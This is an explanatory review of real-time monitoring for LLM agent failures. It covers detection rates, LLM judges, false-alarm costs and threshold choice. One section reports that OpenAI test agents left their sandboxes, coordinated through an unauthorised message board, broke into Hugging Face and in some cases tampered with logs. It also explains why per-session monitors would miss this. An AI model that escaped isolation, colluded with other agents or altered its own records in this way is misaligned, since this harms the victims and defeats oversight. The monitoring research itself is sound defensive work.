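*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, an August 2026 preprint by Sunny Dubey, tests a monitor that needs no examples of failure. At each step, the monitor uses three groups of measurements, or channels. The first represents the step's text as a list of numbers, the second summarises token surprisal, and the third records the action, including the tool, the response time and any error.

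An echo-state network passes these measurements through fixed random connections that retain traces of earlier steps. Training adjusts only the output layer, which predicts the next step's measurements. Training takes 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 seconds for a conventional recurrent network. The monitor divides each prediction error by the usual error in healthy runs and adds up the excess in a separate CUSUM for each of the three channels. The highest sum determines the alarm. A change confined to the four surprisal measurements would barely affect a single average over all 43.

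The separate sums mattered more than the network, since a conventional recurrent network outperformed the echo-state network when Dubey added the sums to it. Scoring a step takes about 200 microseconds, and the total is typically under a millisecond, including the time to collect the telemetry.

The study covers 2,823 runs from three agent frameworks. The agents used three small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all well behind the best models of 2026. Dubey says in the introduction that 770 of the runs used real tools but later says that all of them did, so it is unclear how realistic the data are. He injected most of the failures himself. Detection varied widely by type of failure across nine collections of runs.

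| Failure | Detection rate, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Looping | 48% to 100% |
| One tool error leading to others | 17% to 100% |
| Abrupt change of goal | 66% to 86% in four of five collections |
| Garbled tool result | 5% to 50% |
| Wrong document | 0% to 20% |

Wrong documents are harder to detect than loops and cascading errors, which change what the agent does, because they usually arrive in the normal format and at normal speed. This is a serious gap for the document assistant, whose main job is to find the right passage. Dubey therefore added nine measurements of content, such as how much a search result differs from the query. They raised the detection rate for corrupted content from 27% to 58% and slightly improved detection of the other failures. A wrong but plausible number still can't be detected without an outside source to compare it with. None of the monitors that measured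 surprise at each step detected slow changes of goal either.

Memory of earlier steps was most useful when a run continued long after the failure began. With at least nine further steps, the echo-state network's detection rate was 40 percentage points higher than that of a monitor based on Mahalanobis distance, which has no memory and needs much less computation. With three further steps or fewer, the difference was only nine points. The network would therefore add little in the document assistant's ordinary sessions, which have three requests each.

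### What happens on unfamiliar runs

Dubey also trained the monitor on healthy runs of Qwen2.5 7B and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, keeping the tasks, tools and types of injected failure the same. The AUROC for telling failed runs from healthy ones was 0.527, barely better than chance, and the monitor flagged 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on Llama's own healthy runs raised the AUROC to 0.885, which shows that the failures were detectable but the Qwen baseline was wrong for Llama.

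Recalibration is quick to compute, but the operator first has to collect healthy runs under the new conditions. Dubey requires at least 15, with the same temperature, tools and response times as in live use.

Removing token surprisal made almost no difference. In the four collections that included it, AUROC changed by 0.000 and the detection rate by 0.002. This monitor would work almost as well for operators who rent a model without access to token probabilities. Structured tool results mattered more. These results come from agents that use tools, so they don't settle whether surprisal helps detect faults in long written answers.

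Two outside collections provide a harder test, since other researchers chose the tasks and labelled the failures. One of them, AFTraj-2K, supplied 1,111 healthy and 771 failed runs. The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.745 on these runs but detected only 4.8% of failures at a 5% false-alarm budget, about as many as random alarms on 5% of all runs would have caught. AUROC measures how well scores rank runs across all thresholds, but an operator uses only one threshold, usually a strict one. Failed runs tended to score higher than healthy ones, but rarely high enough to exceed that threshold.

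Many of these runs ended too soon for the sums to build up. In 61% of the failures, the run stopped within three steps of going wrong, and the monitor detected none of those. Only 53 of the 771 failures had at least nine further steps, and the monitor caught about half of them.

The results were better on ATBench, a collection of runs labelled safe or unsafe. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.779 and detected 31% of unsafe runs. It detected 51% of runs in which the agent used more privileges than it needed, but only 4% of those in which the agent gave inaccurate information.

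Failures that occurred without injection were even harder to detect. Dubey ran agents 30 times at a high temperature and got 11 genuine failures. Seven were silent aborts, in which the agent stopped without a useful answer, and three contained invented counts. The monitors ranked failures as less anomalous than healthy runs more often than the reverse, with an AUROC between 0.31 and 0.42, and caught one of the three invented counts. Monitoring against a baseline built at the same high temperature still flagged 36% of healthy runs. Eleven failures are too few to estimate a detection rate reliably, but they give reason to doubt that the figures for injected failures would hold in live use.

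### Checks that need no baseline

A five-line program caught all seven silent aborts, with no false alarms in the 30 runs, by testing whether the final step was empty or contained only a tool call. Dubey also tested three larger checks that use fixed rules rather than statistics.

The total check recalculates a sum from the tool results the agent received and compares it with the agent's answer. The coverage check tests whether the agent made every tool call the task required. The format check compares each tool result with the formats the tool can return. In the rent example, the total check would catch an email with the wrong sum, and the coverage check would catch an agent that opened only two of the three leases.

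The table compares the total check with the statistical monitor on the same runs at two temperatures, and adds the coverage check in a separate row.

| | Temperature 0.2 | Temperature 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught by the total check | 60% | 65% |
| Failures caught with the coverage check added | 96% | 96% |
| Failures caught by the monitor | 54% | 40% |
| Healthy runs flagged by the checks | 0 of 63 | 0 of 38 |
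| Healthy runs flagged by the monitor | 11 of 63 | 6 of 38 |

At the lower temperature, the total check and the monitor caught similar shares of failures, but the monitor also flagged 17% of healthy runs. For the document assistant, that rate would produce more than 17,000 false alarms a day.

Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in the lower-temperature runs, so the comparison on those runs favours them. He then applied them unchanged to 120 new runs. The total check caught 54% of the failures, and adding the coverage check raised this to 93%. Neither check flagged any of the 64 healthy runs. The result held up on new examples of the same kind of task. But zero false alarms in the 127 healthy runs at the lower temperature is still compatible with a true rate of about 2%, which would mean flagging 2,000 honest sessions a day.

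The evidence for the format check is stronger. It raised no alarms in 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of cases of corrupted context, nearly always within one step of the fault.

Rules like these require tasks whose answers software can verify. The operator can recalculate a rent total but can't check a lease summary or advice about a dispute in the same way. The coverage check also needs a list of required calls for each type of task. An operator with a few standard tasks could write such lists, but an assistant that accepts any question would need a statistical monitor for the tasks without one.

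An early alarm is useful only if the system can act on it. Dubey rolled 55 wrong runs back to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts and let it try again. Retrying alone corrected 16% of them. Telling the agent which check had failed, without giving the right answer, corrected 45%. This raised the share of successful tasks across all 120 runs in the test from 52% to 73%, and no correct run became wrong. Also giving the agent the check's findings, which included the correct total in 26 of the 55 cases, corrected only 36% in this sample.

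Retries don't help when the tool is broken, because the agent receives the same bad result again. The system can still save time by ending the run. In the experiments, it stopped loops after ten steps instead of 30. The evidence comes from one author's preprint on narrow tasks, some of which used mock tools, so these gains could be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

### Synthetic faults and real outcomes

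*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) also trains a recurrent network on healthy runs, but compares each sequence of steps with the requested task. One part of the network learns which sequences suit which tasks. Another compresses a sequence into a short list of numbers and reconstructs it from them, and a large error suggests that the steps don't fit together. The method can therefore flag a sensible sequence that belongs to a different task, which a monitor that checks only the order of steps would miss.

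The training set contained 5,752 healthy runs. To create bad examples for testing, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three unsuitable steps into healthy runs. For instance, an agent changing a customer's phone plan might search for new apps. He first tried averaging the representations of all steps and applying standard detectors, including an isolation forest. One bad step made little difference to the average, so none of these detectors had an F1 score above 0.69, compared with 0.92 for his network.

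The precision and detection rates behind that score imply that it flagged about 5% of healthy runs. It also detected 86% of 3,802 bad runs from a security test and 92% of 184 failures of multi-agent systems, but neither collection included healthy runs, so these results don't measure false alarms. Scoring took 32 milliseconds on a graphics processor, which is much slower than Dubey's monitor but much faster than the language models tested for comparison, which took between 557 and 892 milliseconds.

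The inserted steps may have made the test too easy. They lengthened the bad runs, and Advani reports that reconstruction error also rises in long healthy runs, so the network may have detected some bad runs partly because of their length. F1 fell from 0.96 for runs of two to five steps to 0.87 for runs of more than ten. Using GPT-5 to create the faults also favours detectors that recognise the kinds of mistake GPT-5 generates, a risk the paper acknowledges.

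*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains on complete runs labelled as successes or failures. It uses four public benchmarks, covering web browsing, customer service, command-line work and other skills, with 39 models. After each step, a recurrent network estimates the probability that the run will end in failure within a chosen number of further steps. This avoids artificial faults, but a person or an automated check has to judge whether each training run succeeded. The document assistant's operator usually doesn't know whether an answer helped the customer.

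| | Dubey's monitor | Trajectory Guard | PrefixGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Healthy only | Healthy only | Successes and failures |
| Unit scored | Each step | Whole sequence | Each step |
| Main test failures | Mostly injected | Inserted by GPT-5 | Failed benchmark tasks |
| Main result | 0% to 100%, depending on the failure | F1 of 0.88 to 0.94 | 56% to 93% of failures caught |

PrefixGuard's detection rates are averages over different warning periods, measured at a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%. Huang and colleagues set the threshold on separate successful runs, which limits the false-alarm rate on average, but the rate in any particular test can exceed 10%. Some older detectors caught as many failures, but only shortly before the end of the run. In one example, an agent helping a customer restore picture messages kept repeating repairs without changing the phone's network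 mode. PrefixGuard raised an alarm at step 13, seven steps before the run ended in failure.

Huang and colleagues also tested how much the order of steps contributes by comparing their recurrent network with one that combined the steps without tracking their sequence. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision as the threshold is lowered to catch more failures. The recurrent network was better by 2.4 and 0.5 percentage points on two benchmarks and worse by 2.4 and 1.8 on the other two. For predicting these failures, a full record of what happened at each step seems to matter more than remembering the order of the steps. This agrees with Dubey's finding that memory helps mainly in long runs, but order may still matter for faults such as an email sent before the calculation.

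PrefixGuard also converts its predictions into a small map, averaging 5 to 32 states, so that an engineer can follow a run from one state to the next and see where its risk increased. Huang and colleagues combined one such map with five rules for an online shop, such as sending refunds to an approved payment method. Of 265 runs that the benchmark counted as successful, 21 broke at least one rule. A monitor trained only on outcomes would classify all 21 as healthy. The paper does not establish how well the system works on unfamiliar tasks and agents.

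### A statistical pass, then a language model

Detecting some problems requires judging what the agent was supposed to do. A language model can read a session and make that judgement, but reading all 100,000 of the document assistant's daily sessions would be expensive. If a statistical detector first selects the most unusual 1%, the model has to read only 1,000.

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, a service for agents on its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, uses this design. *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a lightweight pass over all traffic that flags sessions for a language model to examine. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* also describes a layer that analyses individual tool calls and their settings. Each finding includes a severity level, an explanation and recommended actions.

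Pogorelec gives the example of an agent with a tool that lists a shop's inventory. A user asks for 100 items at a time, and the agent repeatedly calls the tool from a different starting point until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call fails or openly breaks a policy, but the pattern may be unusual enough for the statistical layer to flag. The language model can then consider whether the user's request and the agent's instructions justify the calls. A competitor copying the catalogue and an employee doing a stocktake could produce the same calls, so the model may need information from outside the session to distinguish them.

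The service analyses copies of the logs separately from the agent, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but it also can't hold back a tool call until the analysis is finished. By the time the model analyses the session, the agent may already have retrieved the whole catalogue. Operators also have to record prompts and answers in full, which increases the privacy risk, and store the logs in a US region.

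Google announced the service in April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*. On 17 September it was still in Private Preview, a limited release that customers have to apply for. Google Cloud's overview gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate. Its developer reference describes a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each finding. A score of 0.9 would be informative only if published test results showed that about 90% of findings with that score were correct.

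Independent tests of language models as judges have had mixed results. In Advani's comparison, Gemini 1.5 Flash reached an F1 score of 0.95 on the synthetic faults, slightly better than his own detector. But when Dubey tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 161 prompts, it detected only 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy cases. Huang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro to predict whether runs would fail within three steps, and it did no better than a simple statistical detector based on action counts. *TrajAD* (2026) reports that general-purpose models struggle to distinguish anomalous runs from normal ones.

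The difference may be due to how visible the problem is to the judge. Any reader can see that a search for apps is out of place in the middle of a phone-plan request. But an agent that is about to fail may have done nothing wrong yet, and a corrupted document may look normal.

Dubey had originally assumed a much better judge, with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. In simulations with this judge, sending it only suspicious steps preserved 82% of the detections obtained by judging every step, with 8% of the calls. With the measured rates, this method still saved calls but preserved only 43% of the detections.

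The judge and the statistical monitor also missed different failures. On the same runs, the judge caught every change of goal but only 18% of cases of corrupted context, while the monitor caught every case of corrupted context. An operator who raised an alarm only when both agreed would miss at least 82% of the corrupted runs. Raising an alarm when either one detected a problem would catch more failures but include the false alarms from both. An operator who uses the judge to filter alarms therefore needs to know its detection rate for each type of failure, and should probably exempt the types it can't recognise from the filter.

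A second layer also can't recover sessions that the first layer didn't select. One precaution is to send the judge a small random sample of unflagged sessions. If it finds five genuine problems in 1,000 sessions, the first layer is probably missing about 500 a day. But such a sample provides little information about problems as rare as the document assistant's 100 hostile sessions a day, because it would contain only one of them on average even if the first layer had missed them all.

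### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Both layers in Google's design examine sessions, but an attack may span many sessions. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards during cybersecurity evaluations.

According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work independently on a difficult test. Each had its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, so a detector would naturally treat each run as a separate session. But about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

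Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The records were detailed enough to show how the group organised itself. Axios reports that one agent created the board and later handed its work to a successor with a larger computing budget, which then assigned jobs to the others. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, reports that some agents tried to tamper with logs as part of their attempts to cheat on the test, so an operator can't assume that records under an agent's control are complete.

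The messages average about 58 per agent. That number might not be unusual for an agent whose job is to exchange files, so a detector that looked at one run at a time could easily miss it. The messages were abnormal because the agents exchanging them were supposed to be isolated from each other. A fixed rule against any contact between such agents would not need a statistical baseline, but it would require records that link each message to both the agent that wrote it and the agents that read it.

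The document assistant could apply a similar rule to files that its agents create. Suppose an agent saves a note, and agents in 40 other sessions open it within an hour, when a new note normally has one or two readers. Each session contains only one extra file access, which is easy to overlook, but counting the sessions that open each file would reveal the connection. This count could also flag a popular template, so the operator would have to check the file's contents.

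Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion before anyone had publicly identified its source. From its records, the company could tell what the attacker had done, but not which model was behind it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Dubach's blog summary of Hugging Face's timeline dates the first recovered action to the early hours of 9 July.

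| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI's agents communicate in unexpected ways through an internal server |
| Early July | Agents compromise the server and cause an outage |
| 9 July | First action that Hugging Face later recovered |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's live systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, source unknown |
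| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face therefore stopped the intrusion about two days after the agents entered its live systems and four days after the first recovered action. These are upper limits on the detection delay, since the company must have noticed the attack before it finished responding. Publicly identifying the source took longer. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI's announcement came five days after the disclosure. The announcement came eight days after Hugging Face cut off access and twelve days after the first recovered action.

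Hugging Face had records of the actions on its systems, and OpenAI had the transcripts of the agents that carried them out. A trace identifier normally connects records only within the systems that pass it on, and an intruder has no reason to supply one. Someone therefore had to match the two sets of records by other means, such as times and network addresses. An operator that monitors its own agents' outside connections can start from the agent's activity instead of waiting for a victim to report an attack.

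Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. OpenAI's technical report dates the agents' unexpected communication to May. Even if it happened on May 31, an alarm at that point could have led OpenAI to stop the agents more than five weeks before the first action that Hugging Face recovered.

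## False alarms: what they cost and how thresholds are chosen

People who see mostly false alarms tend to stop responding, so even an early alarm can be ignored. The share of alarms that are false depends on the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and the base rate, which is the share of all sessions that are hostile.

### From base rate to precision

Let p be the base rate of hostile sessions, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. A fraction pD of all sessions are hostile and raise an alarm, and a fraction (1 − p)F are honest and raise one. Precision is the fraction of sessions raising an alarm that are hostile, or pD / (pD + (1 − p)F).

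precision = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

In the document assistant, p, the share of sessions that are hostile, is 0.1%. Suppose a detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. In 100,000 sessions, it catches 90 of the 100 hostile ones and flags 999 of the 99,900 honest ones, so its precision is 90/1,089, or 8.3%. An analyst has to open about 12 alarms, on average, to find one attack.

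The ratio of true to false alarms is easier to work with.

true alarms / false alarms = p/(1 − p) × D/F

The assistant has 999 honest sessions for every hostile one, so true and false alarms are equal in number only when the detection rate D is 999 times the false-alarm rate F. At 90% detection, F must be 0.09%. Catching more attacks barely improves precision, because D can't rise above 100%. A detector that caught all 100 attacks would have a precision of 9.1%, whereas halving the false-alarm rate instead would raise precision to 15%.

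Of the 98,911 sessions that raise no alarm, only 10 are hostile, or about 0.01%. With no detector at all, the rate would still be only 0.1%, so these sessions are safe mostly because attacks are rare.

The number of false alarms also depends on whether the detector judges whole sessions or individual requests. If it judges each request separately, an honest session of three requests has three chances to raise a false alarm. If the errors are independent, a 1% false-alarm rate per request becomes about 3% per session, and the detector flags about 2,970 honest sessions a day instead of 999.

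### Axelsson's argument and the replies

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this calculation to a hypothetical network with a couple of dozen users that produces a million audit records a day. The network has two intrusions a day, each of which leaves ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be correct. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

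Axelsson assumed that a security officer would tolerate false alarms if they made up no more than about half of all alarms. Nobody had tested this in computer security, so he relied on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships. He concluded that even half was generous, because most operators would have lost faith in the device by then. In the published test results he reviewed, every anomaly detector had a false-alarm rate at least ten times higher than his requirement allowed, while some signature detectors came close to meeting it. The evidence on anomaly detectors was thin because it came from a single study.

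He also acknowledged that the base rate was a guess and that some intrusions are easier to detect than others. A thief who uses a stolen account may leave far more than ten records, which gives an anomaly detector more evidence. He wrote that proving detectors can't meet his standard would take as much work as proving they can. The document assistant's base rate is 50 times higher than in his example, so a higher false-alarm rate is acceptable there.

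Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, object to any fixed target for false alarms because the right number depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If a missed intrusion costs C times as much as responding to a false alarm, responding is worthwhile when there are fewer than C false alarms for each true one. The document assistant has 999 false alarms and 90 true ones, or about 11 false alarms for each true one. Responding to its alarms is therefore worthwhile, despite their precision of 8.3%, if a missed attack costs more than about 11 times as much as responding to a false alarm.

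In their worked example, C is 500 and the traffic comes from a 1998 test with 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 sessions. The lowest-cost setting for one detector caught 72% of intrusions at a false-alarm rate of 0.015%. This implies a precision of about 24%, well below Axelsson's 50%.

But this calculation weights every false alarm equally, while Axelsson was concerned that each one makes people less likely to respond to the next. He cites old advice to burglars to tackle an electronic alarm during working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms. An attacker could similarly get the document assistant's analysts used to false alarms by setting off harmless ones for a week before copying anything.

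*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) takes the opposite view from Axelsson. It concerns attackers who misuse legitimate programs already on a computer. Its models produced far more false alarms than the researchers had expected, and they attributed this to the base rate. They recommend accepting the extra alarms and having analysts sift through them, because a stricter model might miss real attacks. That requires enough analysts. At five minutes per alarm, the document assistant's 999 daily false alarms would keep about ten people busy full time.

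Erbacher argues that analysts should study false alarms as closely as true ones. For example, if 300 of the 999 false alarms came from auditors at a few customers, a separate baseline for those accounts could remove all 300 and raise precision from 8.3% to 11.4%.

### Sommer and Paxson on machine learning

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made a broader criticism. They asked why machine learning had succeeded in so many other fields but was rarely used to detect intrusions. They argued that it is better at finding things that resemble its training examples than at finding something new. A detector trained only on normal activity needs examples of everything normal, and network traffic varies too much for that. Mistakes also do more harm in intrusion detection. A bad product recommendation does a shop almost no harm, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's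 time and a missed intrusion can do serious damage.

"Outside the Closed World" (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between finding something unusual and knowing what it means for the operator. For example, a detector can flag the document assistant's auditors as unusual without establishing that they are harmless.

Sommer and Paxson advised researchers using machine learning to choose a narrow, well-understood threat and to work out why a detector succeeds or fails, instead of only reporting its score. At Alibaba, Du and colleagues similarly gave up some accuracy to get alarms that engineers could act on.

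More recent evidence suggests that machine learning can work well on a restricted task. Roelofs (2024) tested a model that combines weak signals from existing alerts at a company with more than 50,000 employees. The model found all 592 attacks with two false positives, a precision of 99.7%. Its task was easier than that of the detectors Sommer and Paxson criticised, because other tools had already picked out the suspicious events. It can't detect an attack that raised no alert.

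### Fifty signals checked every minute

An operator normally monitors many signals, and each adds false alarms. For a normally distributed signal, a three-sigma rule that looks only for rises fires in 0.135% of minutes when nothing is wrong. With 1,440 minutes in a day, that is about two false alarms a day per signal, or about 97 a day across 50 signals.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of signals. To keep the total at two false alarms a day, each of the 50 signals may fire in only 0.0027% of healthy minutes, which raises its limit from 3 to about 4.04 standard deviations. With the higher limit, a fault that raises one signal by three standard deviations takes nearly seven minutes to detect on average, instead of two.

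The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of alarms that are false, which suits a search where many signals have changed. But when nothing has changed, every alarm is false, and a 10% limit allows false alarms in one minute out of ten, or 144 minutes a day.

Correlation between signals changes how false alarms are spread over the day, but not their average of 97 a day. If the 50 signals are independent, about 94 separate minutes contain an alarm, but if they are all copies of one signal, only about two minutes do, with 50 alarms in each. Real signals fall between these extremes, since requests, tokens and retrievals tend to rise together. An engineer who assumes independence would expect five particular signals to fire in the same minute by chance once in 400 million years, but if the five are copies of one signal, this happens about twice a day.

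The threshold rule in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* accounts for both the number of signals and their correlation. Dubey records the highest score that each healthy run reaches at any step in any channel, then sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of these maximums, such as 5%, exceeds it. This requires no formula for the correlations because they are already present in the healthy runs.

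An operator who compares several settings on the same data also needs to correct for multiple comparisons. Dubey tested five ways of asking an agent to fix its mistakes. Three beat a plain retry at the usual 5% significance level, but only one did after Dubey divided that level by five.

Grouping related alarms reduces analysts' work without changing any threshold. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues describe a November 2021 break-in to a database server at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. It set off about 1,100 alerts, of which 1,069 were for the same kind of login attempt. Merging alerts by machine and type would have left the analysts with seven entries. However, they may miss a second attacker on the same server if the new alerts are merged into an existing group.

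*Ruling the Unruly* (2025) examined the network-traffic rules used by security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. Rules created significantly more work for analysts if they didn't limit repeated alerts, treated failed and successful attacks alike, or matched a general characteristic in the hope of covering more attacks. The study reports that one centre reduced its workload, without losing coverage, by following better design principles. For the document assistant, one such improvement would be to separate jailbreak attempts that the model refused from those it answered.

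### A second review of each alarm

The operator can also pass every alarm to a language model acting as judge, as in Google's design. Dubey's judge detected 54.8% of agent failures, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. If the judge did equally well on attacks and its errors were independent of the first detector's, the document assistant's daily figures would be as follows.

| | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Detection rate |
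|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 90 | 999 | 8.3% | 90% |
| After the judge's review | 49 | 52 | 49% | 49% |

Analysts would have 91% fewer alarms to read, but the judge would dismiss 41 real attacks. These figures are uncertain because the judge's 95% confidence intervals are 44% to 65% for detection and 2% to 13% for false alarms. Precision after the review could therefore be anywhere from 23% to 75%.

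A stricter threshold on the first detector might do better than the judge. Suppose the anomaly scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for honest sessions and 3.61 for hostile ones. A threshold of 2.33 then gives the example's 90% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate. Raising it to 3.63 leaves 49 true alarms, the same number as with the judge, but only about 14 false ones, compared with 52 with the judge.

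The judge could still be useful if the operator treated its verdict as additional evidence rather than a final decision. It labels 45% of bad cases and 95% of good ones healthy, so a healthy verdict lowers the odds of an attack by only about half. A session with a very high anomaly score should therefore go to an analyst even if the judge labels it healthy. Ulvila and Gaffney's analysis of two independent detectors allows for this, since the operator may overrule either one when that costs less.

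The assumption of independence may well be wrong. An auditor who retrieves 2,000 contracts triggers a statistical detector and possibly also a model that reads the session. If the judge wrongly confirmed 20% of the first detector's false alarms instead of 5.2%, about 200 would remain and precision would be 20%. Dependence can also help, because the attacks that the first detector catches may be the most blatant ones, which are easier for the judge to identify. To find out, the operator has to measure the judge on sessions that the first detector has flagged, not on a general sample.

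### A threshold for each response

In response to a detector's score, the system may log the session for later, ask an analyst to review it, slow the user down or block the account. A mistaken log entry does almost no harm, while a mistaken block can stop a customer's work, so logging and blocking need different thresholds.

Let c be the cost of a response to an honest session and b the harm it prevents in a hostile one. If q is the probability that the session is hostile, the response is worthwhile on average when qb exceeds (1 − q)c, or

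q > c / (b + c)

With normally distributed scores whose averages lie d standard deviations apart, this condition gives a threshold for the score itself.

threshold = d/2 + ln[(1 − p)c / (pb)] / d

The table applies the formula to the document assistant, with d = 3.61 and invented costs in euros. Each row shows what would happen if the operator used only that row's response.

| Response | Cost if honest (c) | Harm prevented if hostile (b) | Minimum q | Score threshold | Hostile sessions a day | Honest sessions a day |
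|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.10 | 100 | 0.1% | 1.81 | 96 | 3,550 |
| Review | 10 | 500 | 2% | 2.63 | 84 | 420 |
| Slow down | 20 | 200 | 9% | 3.08 | 70 | 103 |
| Block | 500 | 500 | 50% | 3.72 | 46 | 10 |

The operator can apply all four thresholds to the same score. Most suspicious sessions then produce only a log entry, and the system blocks a user only when an attack is more likely than not. Scores from honest sessions often have a heavier tail than a normal distribution, so the thresholds for slowing down and blocking users would have to be higher.

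The best threshold also depends on the base rate. If a campaign raised the share of hostile sessions from 0.1% to 1%, every threshold in the table would fall by 0.64. In an example from Ulvila and Gaffney, a missed intrusion is 500 times as costly as a false response. The lowest-cost policy is then to ignore all alarms if fewer than about 7 sessions in 100 million are intrusions, and to treat every session as an intrusion if more than 0.71% are.

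Costs like these are hard to estimate, and companies rarely share theirs. *Measuring Intrusion Detection Capability* proposes a measure from information theory that doesn't require cost estimates. A detector's output reduces the uncertainty about whether an attack is under way, and the measure is the fraction of that uncertainty it removes. The operator picks the threshold that maximizes this fraction. The original detector, with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, removes about 48% of the uncertainty. But this method gives the same threshold whether an alarm writes a log entry or triggers a block.

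### Who pays for a wrong block

When the operator of the document assistant blocks an honest lawyer the night before a deadline, it spends 50 euros answering the complaint, and the lawyer and the client bear the other 450 euros of the cost. If the operator counted only its own 50 euros, the formula would lower the blocking threshold from 3.72 to 3.08, and the system would block 103 honest sessions a day instead of 10.

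Wrong blocks fall more often on people whose normal use is unusual, such as those who work at night, write in an uncommon language or use accessibility software that sends requests automatically. Their use will be just as unusual tomorrow, so ten wrong blocks a day may repeatedly affect the same few people.

Blocks that expire after an hour and a quick way to appeal both reduce the damage from a false alarm. Asking the user to sign in again disrupts a legitimate user even less, and it stops a thief who has only the API key, though not a registered customer who is copying documents.

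### Waiting for more evidence

Operators can also reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence before raising an alarm, but this gives an attack or a fault more time to do damage. For the CUSUM in the earlier example, raising the alarm threshold from 5 to 7.4 cuts false alarms from about 46 a month to four, but delays the alarm for a real fault by 2.4 minutes. With one such fault a month, the higher threshold is better unless a minute of delay does more harm than about 17 false alarms.

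A theft of documents could do more harm than a slow rise in answer length usually would. A program that runs three searches a second, each returning five passages, can retrieve up to 2,160 passages in 2.4 minutes. The operator could therefore set a low alarm threshold for retrievals and a high one for answer length.

Because few users are hackers, acting on every signal from an intrusion detector is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies, under which the operator waits after a signal before deciding whether to act.

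An alarm from the document assistant's detector multiplies the odds of an attack by 90, the ratio of its detection rate to its false-alarm rate. A second, independent alarm for the same user multiplies the odds by 90 again, raising the probability of an attack from 8.3% to 89%. But if the user is an auditor whose habits are always unusual, a second alarm is almost certain to follow the first and adds hardly any evidence. A second alarm from a different kind of signal, such as a new network address, is more informative.

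tianpan.co's *On-Call for Stochastic Systems* recommends setting alarms on trends in answer-quality signals, such as a lasting 10% drop, rather than on single bad answers. The post also reports that 75% to 95% of monitoring alerts in cloud systems are false positives, but it doesn't identify the research behind that range.

### Alarm volume and fatigue

The best field evidence on alarm volume comes from conventional network security. Yang and colleagues analysed more than 115 million alerts that the supercomputing centre's network monitoring raised between 2018 and 2022. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Even the lowest daily total is about 2,700 alerts for each of the nine people on its security team, which would take 44 hours to review at one minute per alert. Since 2020, the centre has used a router that handles some alerts automatically, for example by blocking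 the addresses involved.

Only 0.01% of the alerts came from successful attacks, and at least 27% came from failed ones. Another 49% were what security staff call benign triggers, where the rule worked correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation. The alerts' precision is therefore 0.01% if only successful attacks count, and at least 27% if failed attempts count too. In earlier interviews that Yang and colleagues cite, 18 members of security operations centres complained about the number of alerts but did not regard false positives as a problem.

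Four of the 11 successful attacks in the period could not be detected from network alerts. The data come from one research centre with an unusually open network, so the proportions may be quite different elsewhere.

People also get worse at spotting attacks when attacks are rare. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) reviews earlier experiments on this. In one, people practised on simulated alarms of which either 52% or 12% were real threats, then judged a new set in which 32% were real. The 12% group missed more threats and raised more false alarms. In another experiment, participants got worse at recognising malicious emails as these became rarer. Real attacks cause only 8.3% of the document assistant's alarms, so its analyst would have even less practice with them than the 12% group. Yang and colleagues mention a case with severe consequences,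 the data breach at the US retailer Target, where the security team had received alerts but did not act on them in time.

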